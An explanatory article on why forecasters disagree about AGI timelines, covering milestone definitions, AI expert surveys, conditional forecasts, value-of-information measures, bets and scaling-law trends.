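# Cruxes behind persistent disagreement over AGI timelines

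## Timeline forecasts, their milestones and what a crux is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Researchers have polled AI experts about its arrival since at least 2009. The people who now publish forecasts include economists, company heads, users of prediction websites and a few full-time forecasters. They read the same papers and use the same AI systems, but their dates differ by years, and in some cases by decades.

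Almost everyone's AGI forecasts have moved earlier. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, that the community median on the forecasting site Metaculus went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed too. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord cites Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT a forecast of 10 to 20 years counted as short. Many people with "long" timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

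### A timeline is a distribution

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. Forecasters use a distribution because the evidence does not determine a single year. One date could not express the view of a forecaster who takes both 2029 and 2045 seriously.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the best-known people with short timelines, publishes his full probability distribution over arrival dates. Forethought reproduces his early 2026 forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely single year (the mode) was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by then. His median, the year by which he thought arrival as likely as not, was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out a tenth of the probability at each end, ran from 2027 to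 some point after 2050.

The mode comes before the median here because the curve is lopsided. AGI cannot arrive in the past, so the early side is short and steep, while the late side declines over decades. That long tail puts more than half of the probability after the peak.

Confusing a forecast's modal year with its median has caused trouble. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Many news outlets reported it as a prediction that AGI would come that year. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Anyone who took 2027 as the median will think the forecast has failed if 2028 begins without AGI, even though the forecasters considered that outcome more likely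 than not.

Ord suspects that much of the public disagreement comes from people talking about different parts of similar probability distributions. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval that runs from 3 years away to 100. Someone with that distribution can consistently say that AI might transform the world within a few years and that 10 to 20 years is likelier, even though the two remarks sound as if they come from opposing camps. Ord also points to the distributions that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave in 2023 for the same question. Their medians were far apart, but the curves had the same shape and overlapped a great deal, so the distance between two medians exaggerates how differently two people see the next decade.

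### The spread of dates

Some of the earliest dates now come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the group's members expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. SAR is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months before that forecast, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had put the chance of SAR before 2029 at 50%. The group also forecasts Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

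The table lists these alongside the medians of four other forecasters. Dwarkesh Patel hosts a podcast on AI. Erdil co-founded the research group Epoch AI and later the start-up Mechanize.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Source, and when the forecaster gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | SAR | Likely during 2027 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
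| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | Median 2032 | Forethought, from 2025 |
| Metaculus community | The site's own criteria for AGI | Median about 2033 | Sarma and colleagues, early 2026 |
| Toby Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038 | Forethought, 2026 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | Forethought, from 2025 |

The Patel and Erdil figures are from 2025, which is old for this field, and are included here as history. The table also leaves out a large body of more cautious opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters (generalists with outstanding records on short-range questions) and members of the public. Sarma and colleagues report that the median expert on the panel expects AI to have become something like the technology of the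 century by 2040, which is a large effect but a good deal smaller than the automation of all remote work.

Each forecaster in the table predicts the date of a different event, so it is hard to say what the 18-year gap between 2027 and 2045 measures.

### What each milestone demands

Some milestones are much easier to reach than others. A system could qualify as a Superhuman AI Researcher without being able to load a dishwasher or sell a house. Full automation of remote work covers far more jobs but still excludes every job that requires physical work. The milestone in the surveys of AI researchers, described below, requires machines to do everything more cheaply than people.

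| Milestone | Includes physical work? | Must cost less than people? | Requires actual use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | No | Left open | No |
| TED-AI | No | No | No |
| AI able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs | No | Left open | No |
| High-level machine intelligence (every task) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full automation of labour (every occupation) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transformative AI | Not by definition | Not by definition | Yes |

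Transformative AI differs from the other milestones because it is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. An AI that stays in a laboratory cannot meet that standard, however capable it is. Ord uses the term loosely, for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The second condition also requires the AI to be in use in the world.

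Sarma and colleagues describe three general stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Firms then put it into products and daily work, and after that it affects productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. AI researchers mostly forecast when a capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast its effects. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

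Even a written definition of AGI leaves room for disagreement. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", without specifying which work counts or how much of it is "most". In February 2026, contributors to *Nature* argued that the best existing systems were already AGI. Ord sets the bar somewhat higher but grants that the matter is debatable. He compares the threshold to the edge of a cloud on a mountainside, which is obvious from the valley but hard to locate once you are in the mist.

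The abbreviation HLMI ("high-level machine intelligence") can also mislead, because it has had two quite different meanings. In their 2012 and 2013 survey of experts, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for machines that could match or beat an ordinary person in most occupations. The research project AI Impacts, which runs the largest series of such surveys, uses it for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The RAND review, whose prose language models drafted and human researchers checked, at one point attaches the Müller and Bostrom definition to the AI Impacts results. It also says the survey's question about full automation of labour requires economic deployment, although respondents were told that it does not. If a careful review can confuse these definitions, readers who see only the dates in a headline will probably confuse them too.

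### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The AI Impacts survey measured how much wording matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 round. The team wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, around 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method gives the response rate as 15% and lists the precautions. The team kept the topic vague in the invitation, paid respondents, and compared those who answered with those who did not. It found some skew, for instance that people who had taken their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and expected HLMI sooner.

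AI Impacts put most questions to a random subset of respondents, which makes the comparison useful. One group of 1,714 estimated when HLMI would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group of 774 estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

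Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averaged the curves across people. The headline figure is the year at which the average curve crosses 50%.

For HLMI that year was 2047. For full automation of labour it was 2116. The years for a 10% chance were 2027 and 2037.

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers placed full automation more than sixty years after HLMI. On a plain reading, it should come no later than HLMI, because occupations are made up of tasks, and once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation.

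Grace and colleagues say that they do not know why, but mention some differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", which seems unlikely to explain much of a 69-year gap. The order of the questions seems a more likely explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is very hard to automate is likely to give a later date than someone who has thought about "tasks" in general.

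Averaging probably widens the gap too. Suppose four in ten respondents see almost no chance of full automation within two centuries. The other six must then reach an average of about 83% before the combined curve crosses 50%, so a sceptical minority can move the headline year decades later. A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, finds that using the median respondent instead of the average changes the combined forecast substantially, but expresses very little confidence that the median is the better method. It favours pooling the two questions into one forecast, with moderate confidence, and showing the range of individual answers, with very high confidence.

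Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 more years, which is closer to the 24 years from the direct question about HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation.

The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents estimated probabilities for fixed numbers of years ("how likely within 20 years?"), and the other half estimated years for fixed probabilities ("when will the chance be 50%?"). The first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years, and the second gave it the same chance within 17 years. The format alone therefore made a difference of 17 years, which is about as wide as the whole spread in the first table above.

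These numbers are not a reliable guide to how professional forecasters would answer. The survey takes about 15 minutes, and only about a tenth of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Forecasters who publish full distributions and defend them in public may well give steadier answers. Still, the respondents were experts in AI, and their expertise did not keep their answers steady.

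Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, the median forecast for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts has since released a 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Even some of that round's forecasts look too late. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent expected AI to solve a long-open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

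### The condition of no deliberate slowdown

Many forecasts depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat them. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The HLMI question includes the clause about disruption to science, and Sarma and colleagues mostly assume that investment and technical progress will continue roughly as they are now.

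The condition can change a forecast considerably. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of some milestone by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out that date. The overall chance is 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%, so the median moves past 2027 even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed. Two forecasters who report 60% and 45% may therefore agree about everything, if one is giving the conditional forecast and the other the overall one.

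The AI company Anthropic has already made such a choice. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. A no-slowdown forecast excludes decisions like this. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A long pause across the whole industry would have a larger effect, and Lifland and colleagues argue for one in the same post that gives the 2027 date. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a statement by more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies calling for an international effort to develop tools for managing the speed of development.

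### What is left, and what a crux is

Agreeing on the milestone and the conditions removes only some of the disagreement. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil answered an identically worded question about AI able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, but gave very different medians. Sarma and colleagues observe more broadly that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

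It helps to sort disputes by what would end them. A dispute about words ends when both people adopt one definition, which may change the dates they report but not what they expect to happen. A measurement could, at least in principle, settle a dispute about facts, such as how much faster programmers at an AI company work with AI than without it. People can also accept the same facts but disagree about how much weight to give them.

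Disputes over weight are the ones that persist, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides a good example. Epoch AI compared how well people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later had predicted AI's 2025 scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The two groups did about equally well. Those with longer timelines were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. So the groups' disagreement over HLMI did not come from different expectations for the next year's test scores. Epoch AI attributes it to different views of what a high score implies, and gives as its example Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Erdil, who had publicly argued for timelines of several decades.

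A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change a forecaster's timeline. For example, one forecaster might say 2030 on learning that programming skill carries over to running a sales team, and 2045 on learning that it does not. That question is a crux for this forecaster, but not for a second one who says 2045 either way because companies will take that long to reorganise their work. The two have something worth investigating together only if they share a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change both their forecasts. A question can be important or bitterly contested without being a crux for anybody.

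The cruxes that divide forecasters most are fairly well known, and Hastings-Woodhouse sets out many of the arguments on each side in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*. Forecasters disagree about whether more computing power and better algorithms will keep improving AI at the recent rate, whether success on benchmarks carries over to ordinary jobs, and whether AI can pick up what people learn only by doing the work. They also disagree about how much AI already speeds up AI research, and whether automated research would accelerate without matching growth in hardware. For forecasters whose milestone is economic, how quickly firms adopt AI also matters.

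## How to find a crux and measure its value

To find out which of the usual cruxes divide them, two forecasters need to learn which answers would change their forecasts, and by how much. They can use a structured conversation called double crux, conditional forecasts, conditional trees, or a shared model in which they swap settings. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) developed its measures of a crux's value while studying the risk that AI causes human extinction, but the same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no outcome, including AGI by 2030.

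### Double crux

CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a non-profit that teaches reasoning at workshops. Its double crux method needs two people who disagree about some claim A, accept that they might be wrong, and want to find out. They look for a second claim, B, that they also disagree about, where each would change sides on A if they turned out to be wrong about B. In CFAR's example, A is that middle-school students should wear uniforms, and B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes.

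Two people who disagree about a claim, A, first define their terms, with numbers where possible. Each lists their own cruxes before hearing the other's, and then they compare lists. When they find a candidate crux, B, each imagines learning that they were wrong about B and asks whether they would really change their mind about A. If B is as hard to check as A, they look for a crux of B, and repeat this until they reach something they can research or test.

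Sabien writes in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, that the pair have succeeded once they agree to the same if-then statements, even if they get no further. They may still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying, but they now agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent it and shouldn't otherwise. Sabien also says that the method "has yet to receive formal study", so the case for it rests on the experience of people who teach and use it.

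Often no single crux B exists. CFAR mentions people who hold about eight supporting beliefs, any five of which would be enough to sustain their conclusion. Long timelines often have this structure. Someone may doubt continued scaling, benchmarks and automated research, and losing one of those doubts might move their median AGI date only a few years earlier. The method can also fail because the pair rely on their own thinking when they should be reading. One commenter on Sabien's chapter compares this to people with no medical training debating whether a surgeon is cutting correctly, without opening a textbook.

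The strict definition also fits probabilities poorly, because a forecaster who goes from 10% to 30% has learned a great deal without changing sides.

### Conditional forecasts: Ann and Bob

In conditional forecasting, each person gives four probabilities instead of answering "would this change your mind?" They estimate how likely the outcome is, how likely the crux question is to resolve yes, and how likely the outcome would be if it resolved yes and if it resolved no.

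Ann and Bob are two invented forecasters who disagree about how likely AGI is by 2030. Their candidate crux is whether, by the end of 2027, an AI system will have done an ordinary office job as well as a person for six months.

| | Ann | Bob | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030, forecast now | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Crux question resolves yes | 50% | 20% | |
| AGI by 2030, after a yes | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
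| AGI by 2030, after a no | 30% | 5% | 25 points |

The first step is to check that each person's numbers are coherent. Today's forecast must equal the average of the two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each is. Ann's forecast of 60% passes, since 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. Bob's forecast of 10% also passes, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

Ann will move up 30 points after a yes and down 30 after a no. Bob will move up 20 points after a yes and down 5 after a no, an average move of 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points. So the question is a crux for both, although Bob never gets near 50%, and it would not count as a double crux under CFAR's strict definition.

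The answer may not bring Ann and Bob closer together. A no would shrink the gap between them from 50 points to 25, but a yes would widen it to 60, because Ann would gain 30 points and Bob only 20. Ann expects a gap of 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 25 = 42.5 points, and Bob, who thinks a yes is less likely, expects 32.

The figure of 42.5 is also the gap, in percentage points, that would remain between their AGI forecasts if Bob adopted Ann's view that a yes is 50% likely and kept everything else. His forecast would then be 17.5%. Most of their disagreement is therefore about what an AI office worker would imply for AGI, and settling whether one will exist cannot remove that part.

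More generally, if two people agree on how likely a yes is, neither can expect the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts, even if it teaches each of them a lot. Today's gap is the average of the gap after a yes and the gap after a no, weighted by how likely each answer is. (If the answer could reverse which of them has the higher forecast, they should expect the gap to grow.) So CFAR is right to require that the pair disagree about B as well as A.

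### Value of information

Counting percentage points treats a move from 50% to 51% like a move from 1% to 2%, though the second doubles the probability. FRI therefore uses a logarithmic measure. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, define the value of information (VOI) of a crux question c for an outcome U as

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(¬c) × KL(P(U|¬c) ‖ P(U))

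Here P(U|c) is the probability of the outcome after a yes, and ¬c means that the question resolves no. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no outcome it is

KL(p ‖ q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The measure is based on the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Scores closer to zero are better. *Scoring Alternative Forecast Distributions* (2018) explains that if your probability is p, you expect to outscore someone who says q by KL(p ‖ q). VOI applies this comparison to one forecaster before and after they learn the answer to the crux question, and it measures how much they expect the answer to improve their log score.

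With base-10 logarithms, which match FRI's worked figures, a yes is worth 0.098 to Ann and a no is worth 0.080. Her VOI is the average of the two, 0.089. For Bob, a yes is worth 0.067 and a no only 0.007. He puts the chance of a no at 80%, so his VOI is 0.019.

Those numbers are hard to interpret alone, so FRI divides them by the value of being told the outcome itself, which is the most the person could learn. That maximum is 0.292 for Ann and 0.141 for Bob, who has less to learn because he is closer to certain. The question is worth about 30% of the maximum to Ann and 14% to Bob. Real questions scored lower in FRI's 2023 study, where the median participant's best question reached about 5% of the maximum in one camp and 10% in the other.

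Weighting by probability separates a crux from what Rosenberg and colleagues call a red flag, an event that would change a forecast enormously but almost certainly won't happen. It also identifies questions that sound important but aren't cruxes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, a participant with the alias Eve gave a 15% chance to deadly and expensive AI-assisted cyberattacks. Eve's probability of extinction was 3% with or without the attacks, so the VOI was zero.

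### Will the answer narrow the gap?

FRI's measure for two people is the value of discrimination (VOD). It starts from the distance between their forecasts, a and b, counted in both directions because nobody yet knows who is right:

D(a, b) = KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a)

VOD is the distance now minus the distance they should expect after the answer:

VOD = D now − [P(c) × D after a yes + P(¬c) × D after a no]

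Ann and Bob disagree about P(c), so FRI uses the geometric mean of their odds. Ann's odds on a yes are 1 to 1, or 1, and Bob's are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The square root of 1 × 0.25 is 0.5, and odds of 0.5 equal a probability of one third.

The distance between Ann and Bob is 0.565 now, 0.793 after a yes and 0.228 after a no. The expected distance is 0.416, so VOD is 0.149, about 26% of the current distance. Because VOD is positive, this is a convergent crux in FRI's terms. If VOD were negative, it would be a divergent crux, and the answer would on average leave the two further apart. The label describes an average, though, and that average is calculated with a compromise probability of one third for a yes, which neither Ann nor Bob believes.

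### Where conditional forecasts go wrong

In its 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collected only three of the four numbers and used them to calculate the probability after a no. This saves time, but any inconsistency among the three answers distorts the fourth. For example, someone who says 10% overall, 50% for a yes and 30% after a yes implies a probability of minus 10% after a no. FRI's *voivod* software has one function for three numbers and another for all four. Asking for all four seems better, since people can then see the conflict and fix it themselves.

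A harder problem is that "if this happens" can be read in two ways. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of new AI regulation. A law might itself reduce risk, but its passage could also be a sign that AI had become alarming. A forecaster could reasonably lower their risk estimate on the first reading and raise it on the second. Most participants seem to have used the second, which is the right one for VOI, so their answers don't show what effect they think the law would have.

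Two people can also picture different events when they read the same words. Ann may imagine an AI employee that picks up new duties the way a good hire would, while Bob imagines a system that barely gets through six months of routine invoices. If they both saw the same actual event, they might update by the same amount.

### Conditional trees

All of this assumes that someone has already thought of a good question. FRI's conditional trees are a way to get such questions from experts. A tree links a distant outcome to earlier events and shows how much each event would change the outcome's probability.

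McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer first asked for the person's probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10% likely to happen by some early date, often 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. The person chose the best event, made it more concrete and gave a new probability of extinction if it happened. They then repeated the exercise for later dates, assuming the events already chosen had happened.

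FRI's staff turned the results into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters supplied the probabilities needed to rank them by VOI. The team compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher VOI than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

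The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, whose users choose questions because they find them interesting, but it shows that the popularity of a question is a poor measure of how much its answer would change a forecast. It also rests on forecasts from eight people, some made in a minute or less, and the outcome was extinction, so the ranking can't be assumed to apply to timelines. In August 2024 Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the questions to the public.

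Experts tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events, but the team wanted more likely, less dramatic ones. The interviewers also regretted not asking how probable each event was, which they needed to calculate VOI. The method also takes a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews to conduct and 75 questions to write.

### Swapping settings in a shared model

Forecasters who share a numerical model can look for the crux inside it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a spreadsheet that estimated when transformative AI would become affordable to train. It combined guesses about the computing power required with projections of hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending. Kokotajlo spent months replacing Cotra's settings with his own and watching how the estimated date changed. He later recalled that his settings gave a median of about 2030.

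Some of their disagreements hardly changed the result. The disagreement over how much computing power training would require changed it most. Kokotajlo then turned that setting into a question people could debate without the spreadsheet. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021; "OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) asks how likely transformative AI would be if developers had the algorithms and ideas of 2020 but a trillion times more computing power. He described five things they might build, so that a sceptic could say which would fail and why.

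The method needs a model that both people accept and a full set of inputs from each. They replace one person's inputs with the other's, one at a time, record how far the date moves, and rank the inputs by the size of the change. The ranking can depend on the order of replacement. Suppose one forecaster thinks AGI needs 12 more factors of ten in effective computing power and expects half a factor a year, which gives 24 years. Another thinks it needs 6 and expects one a year, which gives 6 years. Starting from the first forecaster's inputs, whichever input they replace first accounts for 12 of the 18 years between them. To correct for this, they can try both orders and report the range.

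A shared model can't reveal a crux that it leaves out. If one forecaster believes that no amount of computing power will produce AI that learns on the job, the closest they can get in the model is to enter an enormous training requirement, which misdescribes their objection. If a model gives 2030 with one person's inputs and a much later date with another's, the result shows which inputs they should argue about, but it doesn't make either date more credible. Later models have made it easier to run this comparison. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* comes with a website where anyone can change the inputs.

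### What makes a crux question usable

A good crux question resolves early enough to be useful, is worded to leave little room for dispute, and has real uncertainty about its answer, but these aims conflict with each other.

The conflict between uncertainty and impact is arithmetic. Suppose Bob gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance. He can give at most an 11% chance to an event that would raise his forecast to 90%, since 0.11 × 90% is already about 10%. Anything that would completely change the mind of someone with a low probability must also seem unlikely to them. FRI's question writers dealt with this by lowering thresholds or dropping conditions, which makes a yes more likely but means it would change forecasters' minds less.

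Questions that resolve early tend to be weaker because the most telling evidence comes late. McCaslin and colleagues compared tree questions with the platforms' questions. The strongest of these tree questions was about events by 2050 and reached 6.3% of the maximum VOI, while the best one resolving by 2030 reached 3.6%. For a forecast of AGI by 2030, a question about the state of AI in late 2029 would be very informative but nearly useless, because almost nothing would be left to forecast by then.

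Wording a question clearly enough to resolve it loses some of its original meaning. One expert wanted to know whether developers would build "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines it. That can't be measured directly, so the final question asked whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident such a system existed. This version is much easier to resolve, but the answer depends partly on Carlsmith himself. The alternative is a long list of thresholds, which takes forecasters longer to absorb and still allows cases that meet every threshold but aren't what the question was meant to capture.

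### Bets

Everything so far relies on people predicting their own future opinions. Ann says she would drop to 30% if the answer were no, but when she gets that answer she may find reasons to stay at 55%. A bet makes it more expensive for her to stay there.

The simplest bet is on the crux question. Ann thinks a yes is 50% likely and Bob 20%, so both expect to profit if Bob sells Ann a ticket for 35 cents that pays $1 on a yes. This bet tests who is better informed about AI office workers, but not whether the question is a crux. To test that, Ann could promise now to sell tickets on AGI by 2030 at 35 cents if the answer is no. If her estimate has really fallen to 30% by then, she will be glad to sell. If she tries to back out, the question wasn't the crux she said it was.

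FRI's numbers can also help the two sides find bets. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculate one side's VOI using the other side's probability of a yes. Bob's VOI is 0.019 using his own probability but 0.037, almost twice as much, using Ann's. She could bet that he will learn more from the answer than he expects. But they should avoid betting on Bob's published forecast, since he could win by refusing to change it.

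A well-known bet is not necessarily a good crux. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor have a wager on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. McCaslin and colleagues found that a forecasting-platform question about the bet gave superforecasters only 0.27% of the maximum information about extinction.

Bets on AGI itself have a deeper problem, which is that AGI could change what money is worth. It might make goods so cheap that an extra dollar hardly matters, or kill the winner. It might also make capital far more valuable. Suppose Ann thinks a dollar after AGI will be worth a tenth as much to her as a dollar without it. She still believes in AGI by 2030 at 60%, but the most she should pay for a $1 ticket, settled in 2030, is

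(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.13

or 13 cents. Anyone reading her probability off the price would take her for someone who nearly agrees with Bob. If she expected money to be worth three times as much after AGI, she would pay up to 82 cents. The price mixes a belief about AI with a belief about money, and the bet alone can't separate them.

Bob could instead pay Ann $100 now, with Ann repaying $200 in 2031 if AGI hasn't arrived. Ann gets the money while it is still useful, and leaving interest aside, both expect to gain. But this is close to an unsecured loan, so Bob has to trust Ann to repay, and Ann might accept simply because she needs $100. Small bets on questions that resolve in a year or two avoid most of these difficulties, which is another reason to look for cruxes that resolve early.

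## Returns to scale and which trend to extrapolate

For many forecasters, the first crux is whether AI will keep improving at its recent rate as developers spend more on it. The two sides mostly accept the same measurements but disagree about which ones to project forward, and for how long.

### What ten times the compute buys

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing and code. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Both stages use algorithms to turn computing power ("compute") and data into a capable model.

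Pretraining follows a fairly regular pattern. Researchers usually measure it by loss, the model's average error when it predicts text it has not seen. A scaling law relates the loss L to the compute C:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the error that no model can remove, because writing is partly unpredictable. The rest of the error is reducible and depends on A and α, which researchers estimate from past training runs. The law assumes that data and model size grow along with compute.

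With an exponent α of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.891). Another tenfold increase cuts about 11% of what is left. Halving the reducible error takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

One side calls this diminishing returns. If a $100 million training run cut error by 11%, the next 11% cut costs $1 billion and the one after that $10 billion. The other side plots error against compute on logarithmic scales, sees a straight line, and adds that developers have kept multiplying their compute. Both descriptions are correct. The two sides disagree about how long compute can keep multiplying and how much an 11% cut in error is worth.

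Small reductions in loss have accompanied large gains in ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the losses of the company's models. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a later model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. That is a drop of only a sixth, though RL also contributed to the difference in ability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

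Better algorithms and data act like extra compute because they let a developer reach a given capability with less of it. Estimates of the size of this effect vary widely. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the compute required for a fixed capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), put the halving time for required compute at about 2 to 22 months, which implies an annual reduction of between 64-fold and about 1.5-fold.

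### Inputs, scores, revenue or output

Forecasters with short timelines tend to extrapolate trends in inputs or benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes a study for Google DeepMind that projected compute, electricity and data to 2030 and found that developers could probably overcome each bottleneck. The study then estimated what AI would be able to do in four fields, including software engineering and molecular biology. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Todd prefers to use revenue because it is the hardest measure to game. Economists more often extrapolate trends in economic output.

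| What the forecaster extends | Recent trend | What the forecaster has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | New AI computing capacity grows about 2.5 times a year | Capability keeps following inputs |
| Benchmark scores | About 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Some score corresponds to AGI |
| Revenue | 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, 8 times (annualised) in early 2026 | Customers pay roughly in line with capability |
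| Economic output | A few per cent a year | AI affects output much as earlier technologies did |

If AGI arrives when the leading AI companies' revenue has grown another hundredfold, it will take 4.0 years at the 2024 growth rate, 3.0 at the 2025 rate, and 2.2 at the early 2026 rate. Todd himself doubted that the fastest rate would last, because much of the growth came from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI.

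Extrapolating economic output at 3% growth a year gives no date at which machines take over most work, so someone who starts from that trend will want to see growth accelerate before expecting AGI soon. Benchmark scores, by contrast, are already rising steeply. Forecasters who start from different trends can therefore disagree by years or decades while accepting the same data.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

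A single benchmark is informative only for a while, since early models score near zero and later ones near the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks (37, by Todd's count) into one scale. It uses results from models tested on several benchmarks to estimate the benchmarks' relative difficulty, then gives each model the ability score that best fits its results.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) spells out this kind of model for a related index of mathematics. The probability that a system answers a question correctly is

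p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. If a is 1, a system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one two units above it succeeds 88% of the time.

The ECI's units are arbitrary. According to the website Globaia, Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Only the gaps between models' scores are therefore meaningful. Old scores can also shift by a few points when Epoch AI refits the index to include new models and benchmarks.

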